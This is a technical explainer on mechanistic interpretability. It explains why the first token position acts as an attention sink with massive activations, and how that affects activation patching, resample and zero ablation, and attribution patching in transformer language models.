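# The beginning-of-sequence position in activation patching and ablation

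## Background: interventions on activations and the unusual first position

Activation patching and ablation are methods for finding which parts of a neural network cause a particular behaviour. A researcher runs the network on some input, overwrites a few of its internal values (its activations) partway through the computation, and looks at how the output changes. If overwriting one component's activations destroys the behaviour, that component probably contributed to it. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms that a person can follow, and they are often used on language models.

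In a language model, these methods give strange results at the first position of the input, which this report calls position 0. The token there is often a special marker that represents no text, yet it receives a large share of the model's attention, and a few of its activation values are thousands of times larger than typical ones. Some ways of overwriting the activations at this position don't change the output at all, while others leave the model unable to predict text.

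### Inside a decoder-only transformer

The models discussed here are decoder-only transformers, which take a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predict the next one. The model keeps one vector per position, several hundred to several thousand numbers long. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result to it. The residual stream at any depth is therefore the original token embedding plus everything that earlier layers added at that position. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer adds its negative.

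Two kinds of layer alternate. An MLP layer (a small feed-forward network) processes each position on its own. An attention layer moves information between positions, through several heads that work in parallel; GPT-2 small, an old model that interpretability researchers still use a great deal, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. From the residual stream at every position, a head computes a query, a key and a value. The query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ give a score, $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of these vectors. The softmax function then turns scores into attention weights:

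$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

The head sums the values using these weights, $\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$, and a final matrix maps the sum back into the residual stream at position $i$. The restriction to $j \le i$ comes from the causal mask, which sets the score of every later position to minus infinity. No position can attend to later ones, so position 0 can attend only to itself.

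The attention weights are positive and add up to one, so a head cannot attend to nothing. If a head attends over 20 positions with equal scores, each position gets 5% of the attention, and the head writes an average of the 20 values into the residual stream whether or not that average is useful. For a single position to get 99% of the weight, its score has to exceed each of the other nineteen by about 7.5.

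A position's key determines how much attention it receives, and its value determines what the head copies from it. A position can therefore receive nearly all of a head's attention yet add almost nothing to the head's output, if its key matches the queries but its value vector has a small norm.

Before a layer reads the residual stream, the model normalizes the vector, rescaling it to a standard size. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula used in the Llama models, which divides the vector $h$ by its length and multiplies by the square root of its dimension, $\sqrt{d}\, h / \lVert h \rVert$. GPT-2 uses a similar method, LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean. Normalization matters a lot at the first position, because one enormous coordinate will shrink all the others towards zero.

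After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at each position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit makes that token more probable as the next token.

### Patching and ablation on one pair of sentences

The *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, which introduces the TransformerLens software library for this kind of experiment, works through a standard example in GPT-2 small. The clean prompt, which shows the behaviour of interest, begins "After John and Mary went to the store". Mary then gives somebody a bottle of milk, and the text stops just before the recipient's name. The natural continuation is "John". The corrupted prompt changes one word so that John gives the milk and the right answer is "Mary". The notebook measures the behaviour as the logit for "John" minus the logit for "Mary" at the final position. This difference is 4.276 on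 the clean prompt and −2.738 on the corrupted one.

The notebook records all the activations from the clean run. It then runs the corrupted prompt many times over, each time overwriting the residual stream at one layer and one position with the clean version, and scores each attempt as

$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}},$$

so that 0 means the patch restored nothing and 1 means it restored everything. In the early layers only the position of the changed name makes a difference. Heads in layers 7 and 8 then move the information to the final position, and from there on that is where patching works. This is activation patching: replacing an activation in one run with the activation from the same place in a run on another prompt.

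Patching can go in either direction. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call it denoising when clean activations go into the corrupted run, as above, and noising when corrupted activations go into the clean run. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. The two tests can easily give different results. Suppose a component works only if two earlier components both supply the right input. Noising finds both earlier components because corrupting either one breaks the later component, but denoising them one at a time misses both because restoring only one has no effect. If either input would have been enough, denoising finds both and noising them one at a time misses them.

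(Terminology is a mess here. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the same family of techniques goes by "interchange intervention", "causal tracing" and "causal mediation analysis", among other names.)

The word "ablation" covers a group of interventions that try to remove a component's contribution, and they differ in what they put in its place:

- **Zero ablation** replaces the activation with zeros.
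- **Mean ablation** replaces it with its average over a set of prompts. A per-position mean averages each position separately; a pooled mean averages over positions too.
- **Resample ablation** replaces it with its value on another prompt. This is the same operation as noising, and it removes what is specific to the current prompt while keeping whatever the two prompts have in common.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend the prompt-based methods where available. They regard mean ablation as slightly more principled than zero ablation, since an activation of zero has no special meaning inside a network. The paper on the interpretability library *reward-lens* (2026) classes zero ablation as out-of-distribution by construction, meaning it puts the model into a state that normal inputs do not produce. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that, for models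 of up to 6 billion parameters, changing the metric or the method of corruption could lead to different interpretability results.

An ablation also involves choosing which positions to change, and it is easy to make this choice without noticing. The TransformerLens notebook demonstrates zero ablation by setting the value vectors of one layer-0 head to zero at every position of a 33-token text, including the first. The model's loss (its average prediction error) rises from 3.999 to 5.453, but this result doesn't show how much of the increase came from ablating the first position.

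An attention knockout prevents one position from attending to another by setting the score between them to minus infinity before the softmax. The remaining attention weights then grow, since they must still sum to one. Researchers also use ablation to test circuits. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a behaviour. To test the claim, they ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how closely the resulting behaviour matches the original, which is called faithfulness. A faithfulness score therefore depends on how they ablate the parts outside the circuit, which may well include the first position.

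### What sits at the first position

Many models are designed to receive a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before the text. This token has its own vocabulary entry but doesn't represent a word. Not all models were trained with one. According to the TransformerLens notebook, Meta's OPT models need a BOS token, but GPT-2 and GPT-Neo do not. GPT-2 uses the same end-of-text token as a beginning marker, end marker and padding.

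*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual packing procedure, in which developers join documents with marker tokens at the boundaries, then cut the result into chunks of equal length. Without a fixed BOS token at the start of each chunk, the first position can hold any token, including one from the middle of a sentence. The BOS token and the first position are therefore distinct, and a model can treat position 0 as special even if no particular token consistently appeared there in training.

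TransformerLens adds a BOS token by default, even for GPT-2, because transformers treat the first token weirdly and this causes trouble on short prompts. The notebook gives an example that begins "Claire and Mary went to the shops" and ends with Mary giving the milk to someone whose name the model must predict. The logit for "Claire" exceeds the logit for "Mary" by 6.754 with a BOS token, but by only 2.782 without one. The tokenizer splits this sentence-initial "Claire" into two pieces, which probably muddles both runs. Without a BOS token, though, the first piece of a name the model needs for its answer is also at position 0, which many heads use for something else.

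### Attention sinks and massive activations

An attention sink is a position that receives a large share of attention from later positions regardless of its content. The name dates from the summer of 2023, when an intern at Meta was trying to make language models handle very long conversations. MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* recounts that the obvious way to save memory was to discard the keys and values of the oldest tokens, but the models produced nonsense as soon as the very first tokens were removed. Plots of Llama-2's attention weights showed that those tokens mattered because they received large amounts of attention across most layers, regardless of what the model was predicting. The term comes from graph theory, where a sink is a node with incoming edges but no outgoing ones.

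*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, cites a finding that in LLaMA and other common models the first token is frequently the most attended one in 98% of heads. Gu and colleagues also find attention sinks in small models and on sequences of random tokens, so the effect does not depend on meaningful text.

There is no agreed threshold for how much attention makes a position a sink. Under one criterion in the survey, a position is a sink if the total attention it receives from the whole sequence exceeds the average total by a large factor, for instance 1,000. But the attention weights from each position sum to one, so the average total is always 1, and no position's total can exceed the number of tokens in the prompt. With that factor, the John and Mary sentence could not contain a sink even if every head put all its attention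 on position 0. For the short prompts used in circuit research, it is better to measure the share of each head's attention that goes to the first position.

The sink position usually stands out in the residual stream as well. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a very few coordinates there take on extreme values. They loosely defined a massive activation as one whose magnitude is above 100 and at least around 1,000 times the median of its hidden state (the residual stream at one layer, over all positions).

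| Model | Largest activation | Second largest | Median | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 1,547 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 781 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 5,296 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 |

In the LLaMA2-7B example, at most four of the roughly 40,000 numbers in the hidden state are massive. They always occur in the same two coordinates, and their values barely depend on the input. In LLaMA2-13B, the largest one had a mean magnitude of 1,277.5 and a standard deviation of 14.6 over 100 text sequences. In GPT-2 small, the corresponding coordinate is number 447 of 768, and it reaches about 3,000 at the first position. Some models, including LLaMA2-7B, also have massive activations at certain later tokens, such as the first full stop, but GPT-2 has them only at the starting token.

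In GPT-2, one coordinate of the residual stream at the first position reaches about 3,000. LayerNorm rescales the 768-number vector to a length of about 28, so this coordinate comes out close to 28 and all the others shrink by a factor of around a hundred. The heads in the middle layers therefore receive very nearly the same vector from this position, whatever the first token is.

Such a vector attracts attention more through its direction than its size. Gu and colleagues found that in LLaMA3-8B, the first token has a much longer residual stream vector than other tokens but shorter keys and values. Its key points in a direction close to that of most queries. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that attention scores tend to be negative between ordinary tokens and slightly positive for tokens with massive activations. This difference is enough for the softmax to send most of the attention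 to the tokens with massive activations.

The attention sink and the massive activation also appear at about the same depth in LLaMA2-7B. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that attention to the first token stays low in the initial layers, then jumps around layer 2 together with the length of that token's vector. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers usually attribute the sink to the massive activation. However, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that a different arrangement of the normalization layers suppresses massive activations while the sinks remain, so the results of an experiment on one may not apply to the other.

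### The resting-place explanation

The leading explanation for why models send so much attention to a position with so little in it is that a head's attention weights must sum to one, even on inputs where the head has nothing useful to add. An induction head, for example, attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies it. If there was no earlier occurrence, the attention still has to go somewhere, and spreading it over the context would write an irrelevant mixture into the residual stream. In the small models that Elhage and colleagues studied, induction heads in this situation attend to the special token at the start. They describe such tokens as a "default or resting position" and observe that the value vectors there are small, so the head adds little to the residual stream. Position 0 suits this role because every later position can attend to it.

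Su and colleagues call this the "no-op" theory in their survey: a head puts nearly all its attention weight on a sink whose value vector has a length near zero, so the head adds almost nothing. There is decent evidence for it. Sinks have small value vectors across many model families. Stronger evidence is that sinks weaken or vanish when researchers remove the requirement that attention weights sum to one, which supposedly creates them. One modified softmax adds 1 to the denominator so that the weights can sum to less than one, and this reduces attention to the first token from 65% to 3.3%. Gu and colleagues replaced the softmax with a sigmoid function, without normalizing the weights, and found no sinks in models of up to 1 billion parameters.

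Attention sinks are defined by the attention they receive, not by this explanation for it. Su and colleagues concede that it remains unclear how the value vectors become so small, and there are other accounts of what the attention is for. One, summarised by MIT HAN Lab, is that sinks keep deep models from blending the information at different positions too thoroughly. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* proposes that sinks bias certain heads towards nearby words. The 2024 paper on massive activations describes sinks as fixed biases. A head that attends to the sink adds a small constant vector, which later layers may depend on.

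For many purposes one could leave this unsettled, since "almost nothing" and "a small constant" are hard to tell apart while the model runs undisturbed. They differ once somebody intervenes. If the sink's value vectors contribute nothing, replacing them should be harmless as long as the keys still attract the attention. If they supply a constant, replacing them removes something the model relies on at every later position. And if an intervention destroys the keys, the heads have lost their resting place and their attention falls on ordinary tokens, so that they start writing things they would otherwise have kept out. (Zeroing just the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, four numbers at most, is enough to wreck the model.)

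An ablation is meant to remove a component's contribution and show how the model does without it. The position of "Mary" in the sentence about the store holds a fact that the answer depends on, so the effect of ablating it is fairly easy to interpret. The first position holds hardly any information about the sentence, but heads throughout the network depend on it, and most attend to it by default. It is therefore less clear what ablating it means.

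## Resample ablation and patching: why replacing the first position often changes nothing

If both prompts begin with the same token, resample ablation at the first position has exactly zero effect at every layer and for every component, and one can prove this without running the model. The same is true at every position in an opening passage that the two prompts share. If the first tokens differ, the effect may not be zero, but in many models it probably becomes very small after the first few layers.

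### Why position 0 is the same on every prompt

Let $x_\ell$ be the residual stream at position 0 as it enters layer $\ell$. We can show by induction over the layers that $x_\ell$ depends on no part of the prompt except the token at position 0.

Before the first layer, $x_0$ is the embedding of the first token plus, in models like GPT-2, a learned vector for position 0, so it does not depend on any other token.

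Now suppose that $x_\ell$ depends only on the first token. Every head computes its query, key and value at position 0 from $x_\ell$, so these depend only on the first token too. Because of the causal mask, position 0 attends only to itself, and a softmax over one score is always 1:

$$A_{00} = \frac{e^{s_{00}}}{e^{s_{00}}} = 1$$

The head's weighted sum of values is therefore just $v_0$. Let $N$ be the normalization, and $W_V^h$ and $W_O^h$ the value and output matrices of head $h$. Leaving out bias terms, which are constants, the layer computes

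$$y = x_\ell + \sum_h W_O^h W_V^h N(x_\ell), \qquad x_{\ell+1} = y + \text{MLP}(N(y))$$

No other position appears on the right-hand side, so $x_{\ell+1}$ depends only on the first token as well, which completes the induction.

This result depends entirely on the causal mask, which stops position 0 from attending to later tokens. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) states the attention step in the same form, then lifts the mask for the BOS position alone, at one layer, while the model reads the prompt. The attention output at BOS becomes a weighted average of values from the whole prompt, so from that layer on, position 0 carries information about the prompt. Patching position 0 above that layer in the modified model could therefore have an effect.

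Attention still updates the first token, which is consistent with the proof. Each head adds the token's own value vector, mapped through the output matrix. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues point out that the attention block at this position reduces to the same linear map for every prompt. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, correctly writes that other tokens never update the first token, but overstates the point by adding that the attention mechanism never updates it.

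Replacing the query at position 0 with another prompt's query, zeros or noise never changes the model's output, because the softmax at that position gives 1 whatever the query is. Replacing the key or value can change the output, because later positions use them.

In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) describe position 0 as a closed dynamical system that starts from an embedding, with each state determining the next without outside input. They checked this with eight prompts in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, always placing BOS first. The vector at position 0 had zero standard deviation across prompts at every layer they measured, while the vector at the next position varied. In Llama-3.2-3B, the length of the position 0 vector grows from 1.1 at the embedding to about 594 in the middle layers, and all of this growth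 follows from the BOS embedding.

The consequence for patching is immediate. Let $M(x)$ be the behaviour measured on prompt $x$, and let $n(x)$ be the activation of some component at position 0. Patching from prompt $x'$ has the effect

$$M\big(x \mid n \leftarrow n(x')\big) - M(x)$$

When the two prompts share their first token, $n(x') = n(x)$, so the patch replaces a value with an identical one. This holds for noising and denoising, and for any group of position-0 components patched together, though rounding can cause tiny differences between runs. So resample ablation of everything outside a circuit leaves the sink's keys and values unchanged if the replacement prompts start with the same token as the original.

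Replacing the vector with a different one can have a measurable effect. Ruscio and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.2-3B, which uses rotary position encodings. These rotate queries and keys so that attention scores should depend only on the distance between two positions, but some dependence on absolute position remains. To isolate the part that comes from the residual stream, they removed the causal mask and measured how much absolute position explains beyond distance. Replacing the BOS embedding with a random token's embedding reduced this measure from 0.115 to 0.068 for the first five query positions, a 40% reduction.

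That 40% needs careful interpretation because, without the mask, position 0 attends to the whole prompt and the system is no longer closed. Ruscio and colleagues got a more suggestive result when they replaced the residual stream at position 0, at every layer, with an average over mid-sequence positions of the same prompt, which raised the measure to 0.147. They take this to mean that the vector's important property is that it stays fixed across prompts. Resampling from another prompt that starts with BOS preserves this property, so a zero effect is compatible with the model depending heavily on the position.

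### Shared prefixes, and the zeros in a heatmap

The same induction applies to a shared prefix of any length, because activations at position $i$ depend only on tokens at positions 0 to $i$. If two prompts agree on their first $p$ tokens, their activations at positions 0 to $p-1$ are identical at every layer, and patching any of them from one prompt to the other has no effect. From position $p$ onward, activations can differ even where the tokens agree again, because those positions can attend to earlier positions where the tokens differ.

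In chat models, the shared prefix can cover most of the prompt. A chat template puts a system prompt and role markers before the user's text, so two conversations that differ only in the user's question share every token before the first difference. If the template puts 200 tokens before the user's text, a heatmap with one column per token will begin with at least 200 columns that show no effect.

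Some standard examples also have long shared prefixes. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) lists three single pairs of prompts, and all six prompts begin with BOS. In one pair, Michael and Jessica go to the bar, and then either Michael or Ashley gives somebody a drink. Both prompts have 15 tokens and they share the first ten, so the patching effect is zero by construction at two thirds of the positions. Another pair uses random text and shares only BOS.

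Their shortest pair of prompts is convenient for working out a whole heatmap. The first prompt is BOS, "City: Barcelona", a line break and "Country:", which the model should continue with "Spain". The second replaces "Barcelona" with "Beijing", so its answer is "China". Both prompts have seven tokens and differ only at position 3. In the table, 0 marks an effect that must be zero, "?" marks an effect that we can only find by running the model, and "full" marks a patch that turns one prompt's output entirely into the other's.

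| Patched activation | 0: BOS | 1: City | 2: colon | 3: city name | 4: line break | 5: Country | 6: colon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream entering the first layer | 0 | 0 | 0 | full | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Queries, keys, values, first layer | 0 | 0 | 0 | ? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Head outputs, first layer | 0 | 0 | 0 | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Any activation, middle layers | 0 | 0 | 0 | ? | ? | ? | ? |
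| Keys and values, last layer | 0 | 0 | 0 | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Queries and head outputs, last layer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ? |
| Residual stream leaving the last layer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | full |

The zeros in the first three columns come from the shared prefix. Those on the right of the first two rows have a similar cause, because a line break has the same activation in both prompts before any attention has taken place. The zeros in the last two rows arise because the answer depends only on the final position, which earlier positions can no longer affect.

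For a 12-layer model, a heatmap of the residual stream entering each layer would have 84 cells. Of these, 36 are zero because the prompts share a prefix, and another three are zero because only the city's embedding differs in the first row. Although these 39 values are known before the experiment starts, they are useful for checking the code, because a clearly non-zero value points to a mistake such as an extra BOS token or padding in one of the prompts.

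The sink can play a different role in the two runs even when the first column is blank. Its key and value are constant, but queries at later positions are not, so the share of attention that a head gives the sink can change from prompt to prompt. Suppose a head attends mostly to BOS in one prompt and to a name in the other. Patching position 0 will never reveal this difference, but patching the head's query at the later position can.

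### Attribution patching and heads at rest

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every component, which becomes expensive. Kramár and colleagues count $2.7 \times 10^9$ neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, by treating the rest of the model as linear:

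$$\hat{I}(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)^{\top} \frac{\partial M(x)}{\partial n}$$

The first factor is the difference between the two activations. This difference is zero at position 0 and throughout a shared prefix, so the estimate is zero however large the gradient is. Attribution patching has no approximation error at these positions.

Elsewhere, attribution patching can fail badly, and attention sinks make one of the failures likely. Kramár and colleagues found that it often misses important queries and keys because of saturated softmaxes. When nearly all of a head's attention is on one position, as commonly happens with a sink, a small change in the scores hardly changes the weights, so the gradient is close to zero. But a patch can change the scores enough to move the attention to another position.

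In a toy example, a head can attend to either the sink or a name. On the original prompt, the sink's score is higher by 5, so the name gets 0.7% of the attention. The other prompt's query makes the name's score higher by 3, so patching it in raises the name's share to 95.3%, an increase of 0.946. The gradient of the name's attention weight $A$ with respect to its score is $A(1-A)$, or about 0.0066 on the original prompt. The score difference changes by 8, so the linear estimate of the increase is only 0.053, which is too small by a factor of about 18.

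AtP\*, the improved method that Kramár and colleagues propose, fixes this by recomputing the softmax. For a query, it combines the query from one prompt with the keys from the other, computes the resulting attention weights, and multiplies the change in those weights by the gradient with respect to them. Only the computation after the softmax is still approximated linearly. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes. On the Barcelona pair in Pythia-12B, the fix recovered many of the missed queries and keys.

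What this means for the sink depends on which activation one patches. The key at position 0 is the same in both prompts, so recomputing the softmax gives the same weights and the estimate stays at zero, correctly. The query of a head resting on the sink may also score close to zero under plain attribution patching, but there the small number may be an artefact. In a search for heads that switch on for one prompt and rest on the other, it is worth recomputing the softmax or running the exact patch. (If the query doesn't differ between the prompts, its effect is zero by construction as well. Kramár and colleagues also patch each head's output, partly because of such cases.)

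A more recent correction keeps the next term of the Taylor expansion. With $\delta = n(x') - n(x)$ and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of $M$, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate the effect as

$$\nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H \delta$$

Both terms contain $\delta$, so this estimate is zero at position 0 too. For the toy head, the methods give these estimates of the increase in attention to the name:

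| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Exact value, which recomputing the softmax also gives | 0.946 |
| Gradient alone | 0.053 |
| Gradient and second-order term | 0.263 |
| The same in five smaller steps | 0.972 |

A single second-order step helps but still misses most of the change, because it extrapolates from a point where the curve is nearly flat. The five-step version corresponds to a variant Zhang and Wang recommend for large changes. They needed it on one task in Pythia-410M, a name-swapping task like the one with Michael and Jessica. A single step overshot on that task and raised the error from 22% to 47%. Five steps reduced the error to 18%.

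Zhang and Wang's direct comparison favours the second-order method. On attention heads in Pythia-410M, the error was 4.4% for plain attribution patching, 2.9% for AtP\* (in their reimplementation) and 1.0% for the second-order correction. But they patched the outputs of heads, which come after the head's own softmax, whereas the AtP\* fix is designed for queries and keys. So this result doesn't show which method is better at finding a head that attends mostly to the sink. Zhang and Wang also object to local fixes more generally, arguing that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds, which recomputing one softmax does not address.

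In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) run the exact patch on a sample of components and add the median error to all the remaining estimates. On a single prompt, this lowered the error by up to 26%. Applying this correction to components split by position, however, would turn correct zeros in the shared prefix into non-zero values, so it would be sensible to leave those positions out of both the sample and the correction.

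### Prompts whose first tokens differ

Without a BOS token, the prompts begin with the city, as in "Barcelona is in" and "Beijing is in" (assuming each name is a single token). The proof still applies to each prompt separately, but the two prompts now start from different embeddings. At position 0, only patching the query is still certain to have no effect. Patching this position at the first layer replaces the only word that differs, so it has the full effect of changing the city.

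In many models, the differences between tokens at position 0 probably don't last long. Sun and colleagues put every item in the vocabulary at position 0 in seven Llama and Qwen models, and over 98% of them produced massive activations there. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 out of 32,000 did. The exceptions were mostly rare characters from scripts with little training data. The second layer's MLP creates the massive activations in Llama 2 7B. The vectors of different tokens with massive activations vary before this MLP but point in almost the same direction after it, with cosine similarities close to 1.

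*What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B without BOS, the vectors at position 0 converged to one direction within two layers across 1,024 text samples. Sun and colleagues (2024) also measured the small spread of massive activations on sequences without BOS, so a repeated first token can't explain it.

The first position can attend only to itself. This isolation makes resampling ineffective under a shared BOS, and it probably also makes different first tokens converge. At position 0, attention applies the same linear map on every prompt, and Sun and colleagues argue that this steers the vector towards a direction that the MLP then amplifies. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) tested the role of isolation in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* by forcing position 16 to attend only to itself in sequences without BOS. In Llama-3.2-3B, this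 raised the share of heads for which position 16 was a sink from 0.1% to 74%.

Once the massive activations appear, normalization shrinks everything else at position 0, including what remains of the city's name. Peng and colleagues derive how a small change $\delta$ to a vector $x$ of dimension $d$ comes through normalization. They use the result to explain stability during training, but the algebra also holds for a patch:

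$$N(x + \delta) - N(x) \approx \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\lVert x \rVert}\, \delta_\perp$$

Here $\delta_\perp$ is the part of the change perpendicular to $x$, and the part along $x$ disappears. In Llama-3.2-3B, Ruscio and colleagues measured a vector at position 0 (with BOS) around 14 times as long as those at typical later positions. The same difference between two prompts would therefore have about a fourteenth of the effect there.

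Swapping the first token changes its content in the early layers, including whatever the first heads copy from it to later positions. In the middle layers, the swap hardly changes the massive activations, and the position remains an attention sink. For the two cities in Llama 2 7B, one would expect a heatmap with strong effects at position 0 in the first two rows and faint ones below. The effects might increase slightly at the bottom, because a late MLP cancels the massive activations and one more attention layer can still read the position after that.

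Replacing the first token can still change the output of heads that attend to position 0. Ruscio and colleagues ran Qwen-2.5-3B, which has no BOS token, on 300 prompts that differed only in the first token. They took two heads in layer 5 that attend almost entirely to position 0, and reduced each head's output to its main direction of variation. The identity of the first token explained 91% and 86% of the variance along that direction. But nothing else in the prompts varied, so any variation had to come from the first token, and the percentages don't measure how large that variation is compared with the head's whole output.

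Ruscio and colleagues also report that replacing BOS with a random uncommon token suppresses the sink in Llama-3.2-1B, which would make swapping first tokens far more disruptive. This is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. In the same model, Peng and colleagues counted position 0 as a sink for 79% of heads without BOS and 90% with it, and nearly all of the loss was in the first two layers. When Ruscio and colleagues moved BOS to position 8, a substantial sink remained at position 0.

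Some models depend on the BOS token itself. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, Peng and colleagues found that removing it cut the share of heads with a sink at position 0 from 87% to 2%. They attribute this to sliding-window attention, in which later tokens in a long text can't attend to the first one, so the model never learns to use the position itself. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that without BOS, Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B have no massive activations, and those in the Gemma-3 models become much smaller. In these models, the effect of replacing the first word may not fade after a few layers, because that word lacks the massive activations that would otherwise outweigh its content.

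The shortcut methods also become less reliable when the effect isn't zero by construction. Zhang and Wang found a median error of 45% for attribution patching on whole residual-stream vectors in Pythia-410M, against about 4% on the outputs of attention heads. If the model accepts a BOS token, the simplest remedy is to put one in front of both prompts. The city then moves to position 1, so patching it no longer patches the sink, and the column for position 0 is exactly zero again.

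## Zero ablation: why removing the sink breaks the whole model

Zero ablation can measure how much a model depends on position 0. Resample ablation can't do this when the two prompts share a first token, because it then leaves that position unchanged. In LLaMA2-13B, setting two numbers at position 0 to zero destroys the model's ability to predict text, but the same edit has almost no effect in several other models. The outcome also depends on whether the researcher zeroes the massive activations, the layer output that creates them, the token embedding or the whole vector.

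### Zeroing the massive activations

In the central experiment, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B normally up to the layer where massive activations first appear, which is layer 2 in the smaller model and layer 4 in the larger one. They overwrote only the massive activations at that layer, then let the computation continue without further edits. One version set the massive activations to zero, and the other set them to their averages over 100 text sequences.

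They measured perplexity on three collections of text and average accuracy on five multiple-choice benchmarks. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a perplexity of 5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

| Model | Massive activations | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | unchanged | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
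| LLaMA2-7B | set to zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | set to mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | unchanged | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | set to mean | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

Three of the benchmarks have two answer choices per question and the other two usually have four, so random guessing would average about 40%. Both models scored slightly below that after zeroing.

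The infinite perplexity is probably a numerical artefact. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* repeated the experiment on LLaMA2-7B and got a WikiText perplexity of 8,115 without a BOS token, as in the original experiment, and 8,977 with one. Giving all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability would produce a perplexity of 32,000, so the damaged model is still a bit better than uniform guessing.

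The LLaMA2-13B result better isolates the effect of position 0 because both of the model's massive activations are there. LLaMA2-7B also has massive activations at the first full stop or line break, so zeroing them all disabled two sinks at once.

Sun and colleagues also zeroed as many activations of about median size, and performance didn't drop. This rules out the possibility that zeroing any four activations would break the model, but it's a fairly weak control. In LLaMA2-7B, an activation of median size has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so zero is well within its normal range. The largest massive activation has a mean of 2,556.8 and a standard deviation of 141.0, so zero is 18 standard deviations from the mean. In LLaMA2-13B, the distance is 87 standard deviations.

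Setting the same coordinates to their means is the more informative comparison. It does no harm, so the model needs these values to be roughly normal but makes little use of how they vary from text to text. (The mean has to come from the positions that have massive activations, since an average over all positions would be far smaller.)

Normalization probably removes even the variation that exists. The second massive activation in LLaMA2-7B has a mean of −1,507.0 and a standard deviation of 83.0, which is 5.5% of the mean, the same percentage as for the first. Sun and colleagues (2026) report that massive activations keep almost fixed ratios to one another. If these two rise and fall together, only the vector's length changes, and the next layer divides by that length.

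### How the damage spreads

To follow the edit through the network, take a vector with 4,096 coordinates, as in LLaMA2-7B. Give two of them the measured means of 2,556.8 and −1,507.0. Assume that each of the others has a size of 0.4, which is roughly in line with the median of 0.2 across the hidden state. (The real vector is less uniform than this, so the numbers below are only illustrative.)

The vector's length is about 2,968. Llama's normalization rescales it to 64, which turns the two massive coordinates into 55.1 and −32.5 and each of the others into about 0.009. If the two massive coordinates are set to zero, the length before normalization is only about 26, so each remaining coordinate becomes about 1.0 after normalization. Zeroing the two coordinates therefore amplifies the others by a factor of about 116 and rotates the normalized vector by almost 90 degrees.

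This change of direction matters much more than the change of length. Peng and colleagues cite an experiment in which merely scaling up an ordinary token's vector did not turn the token into a sink.

A head computes its key from the normalized vector. Before the edit, the key at position 0 is very nearly

$$k_0 \approx 55.1\, w_a - 32.5\, w_b$$

where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the rows of the key matrix for the two massive coordinates. Sun and colleagues (2026) found that the keys of sink tokens usually lie in a space of only one or two dimensions, close to the queries from ordinary tokens. Zeroing removes both terms. The new key comes from thousands of coordinates that contributed almost nothing before, and nothing in training has aligned it with the queries. Its score should therefore fall to about the level of everybody else's.

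The softmax then hands the sink's share of attention to the other tokens. Suppose the sink has a score of 5 and twenty other tokens have scores of 0. The sink receives

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 20} = \frac{148.4}{168.4} \approx 88\%$$

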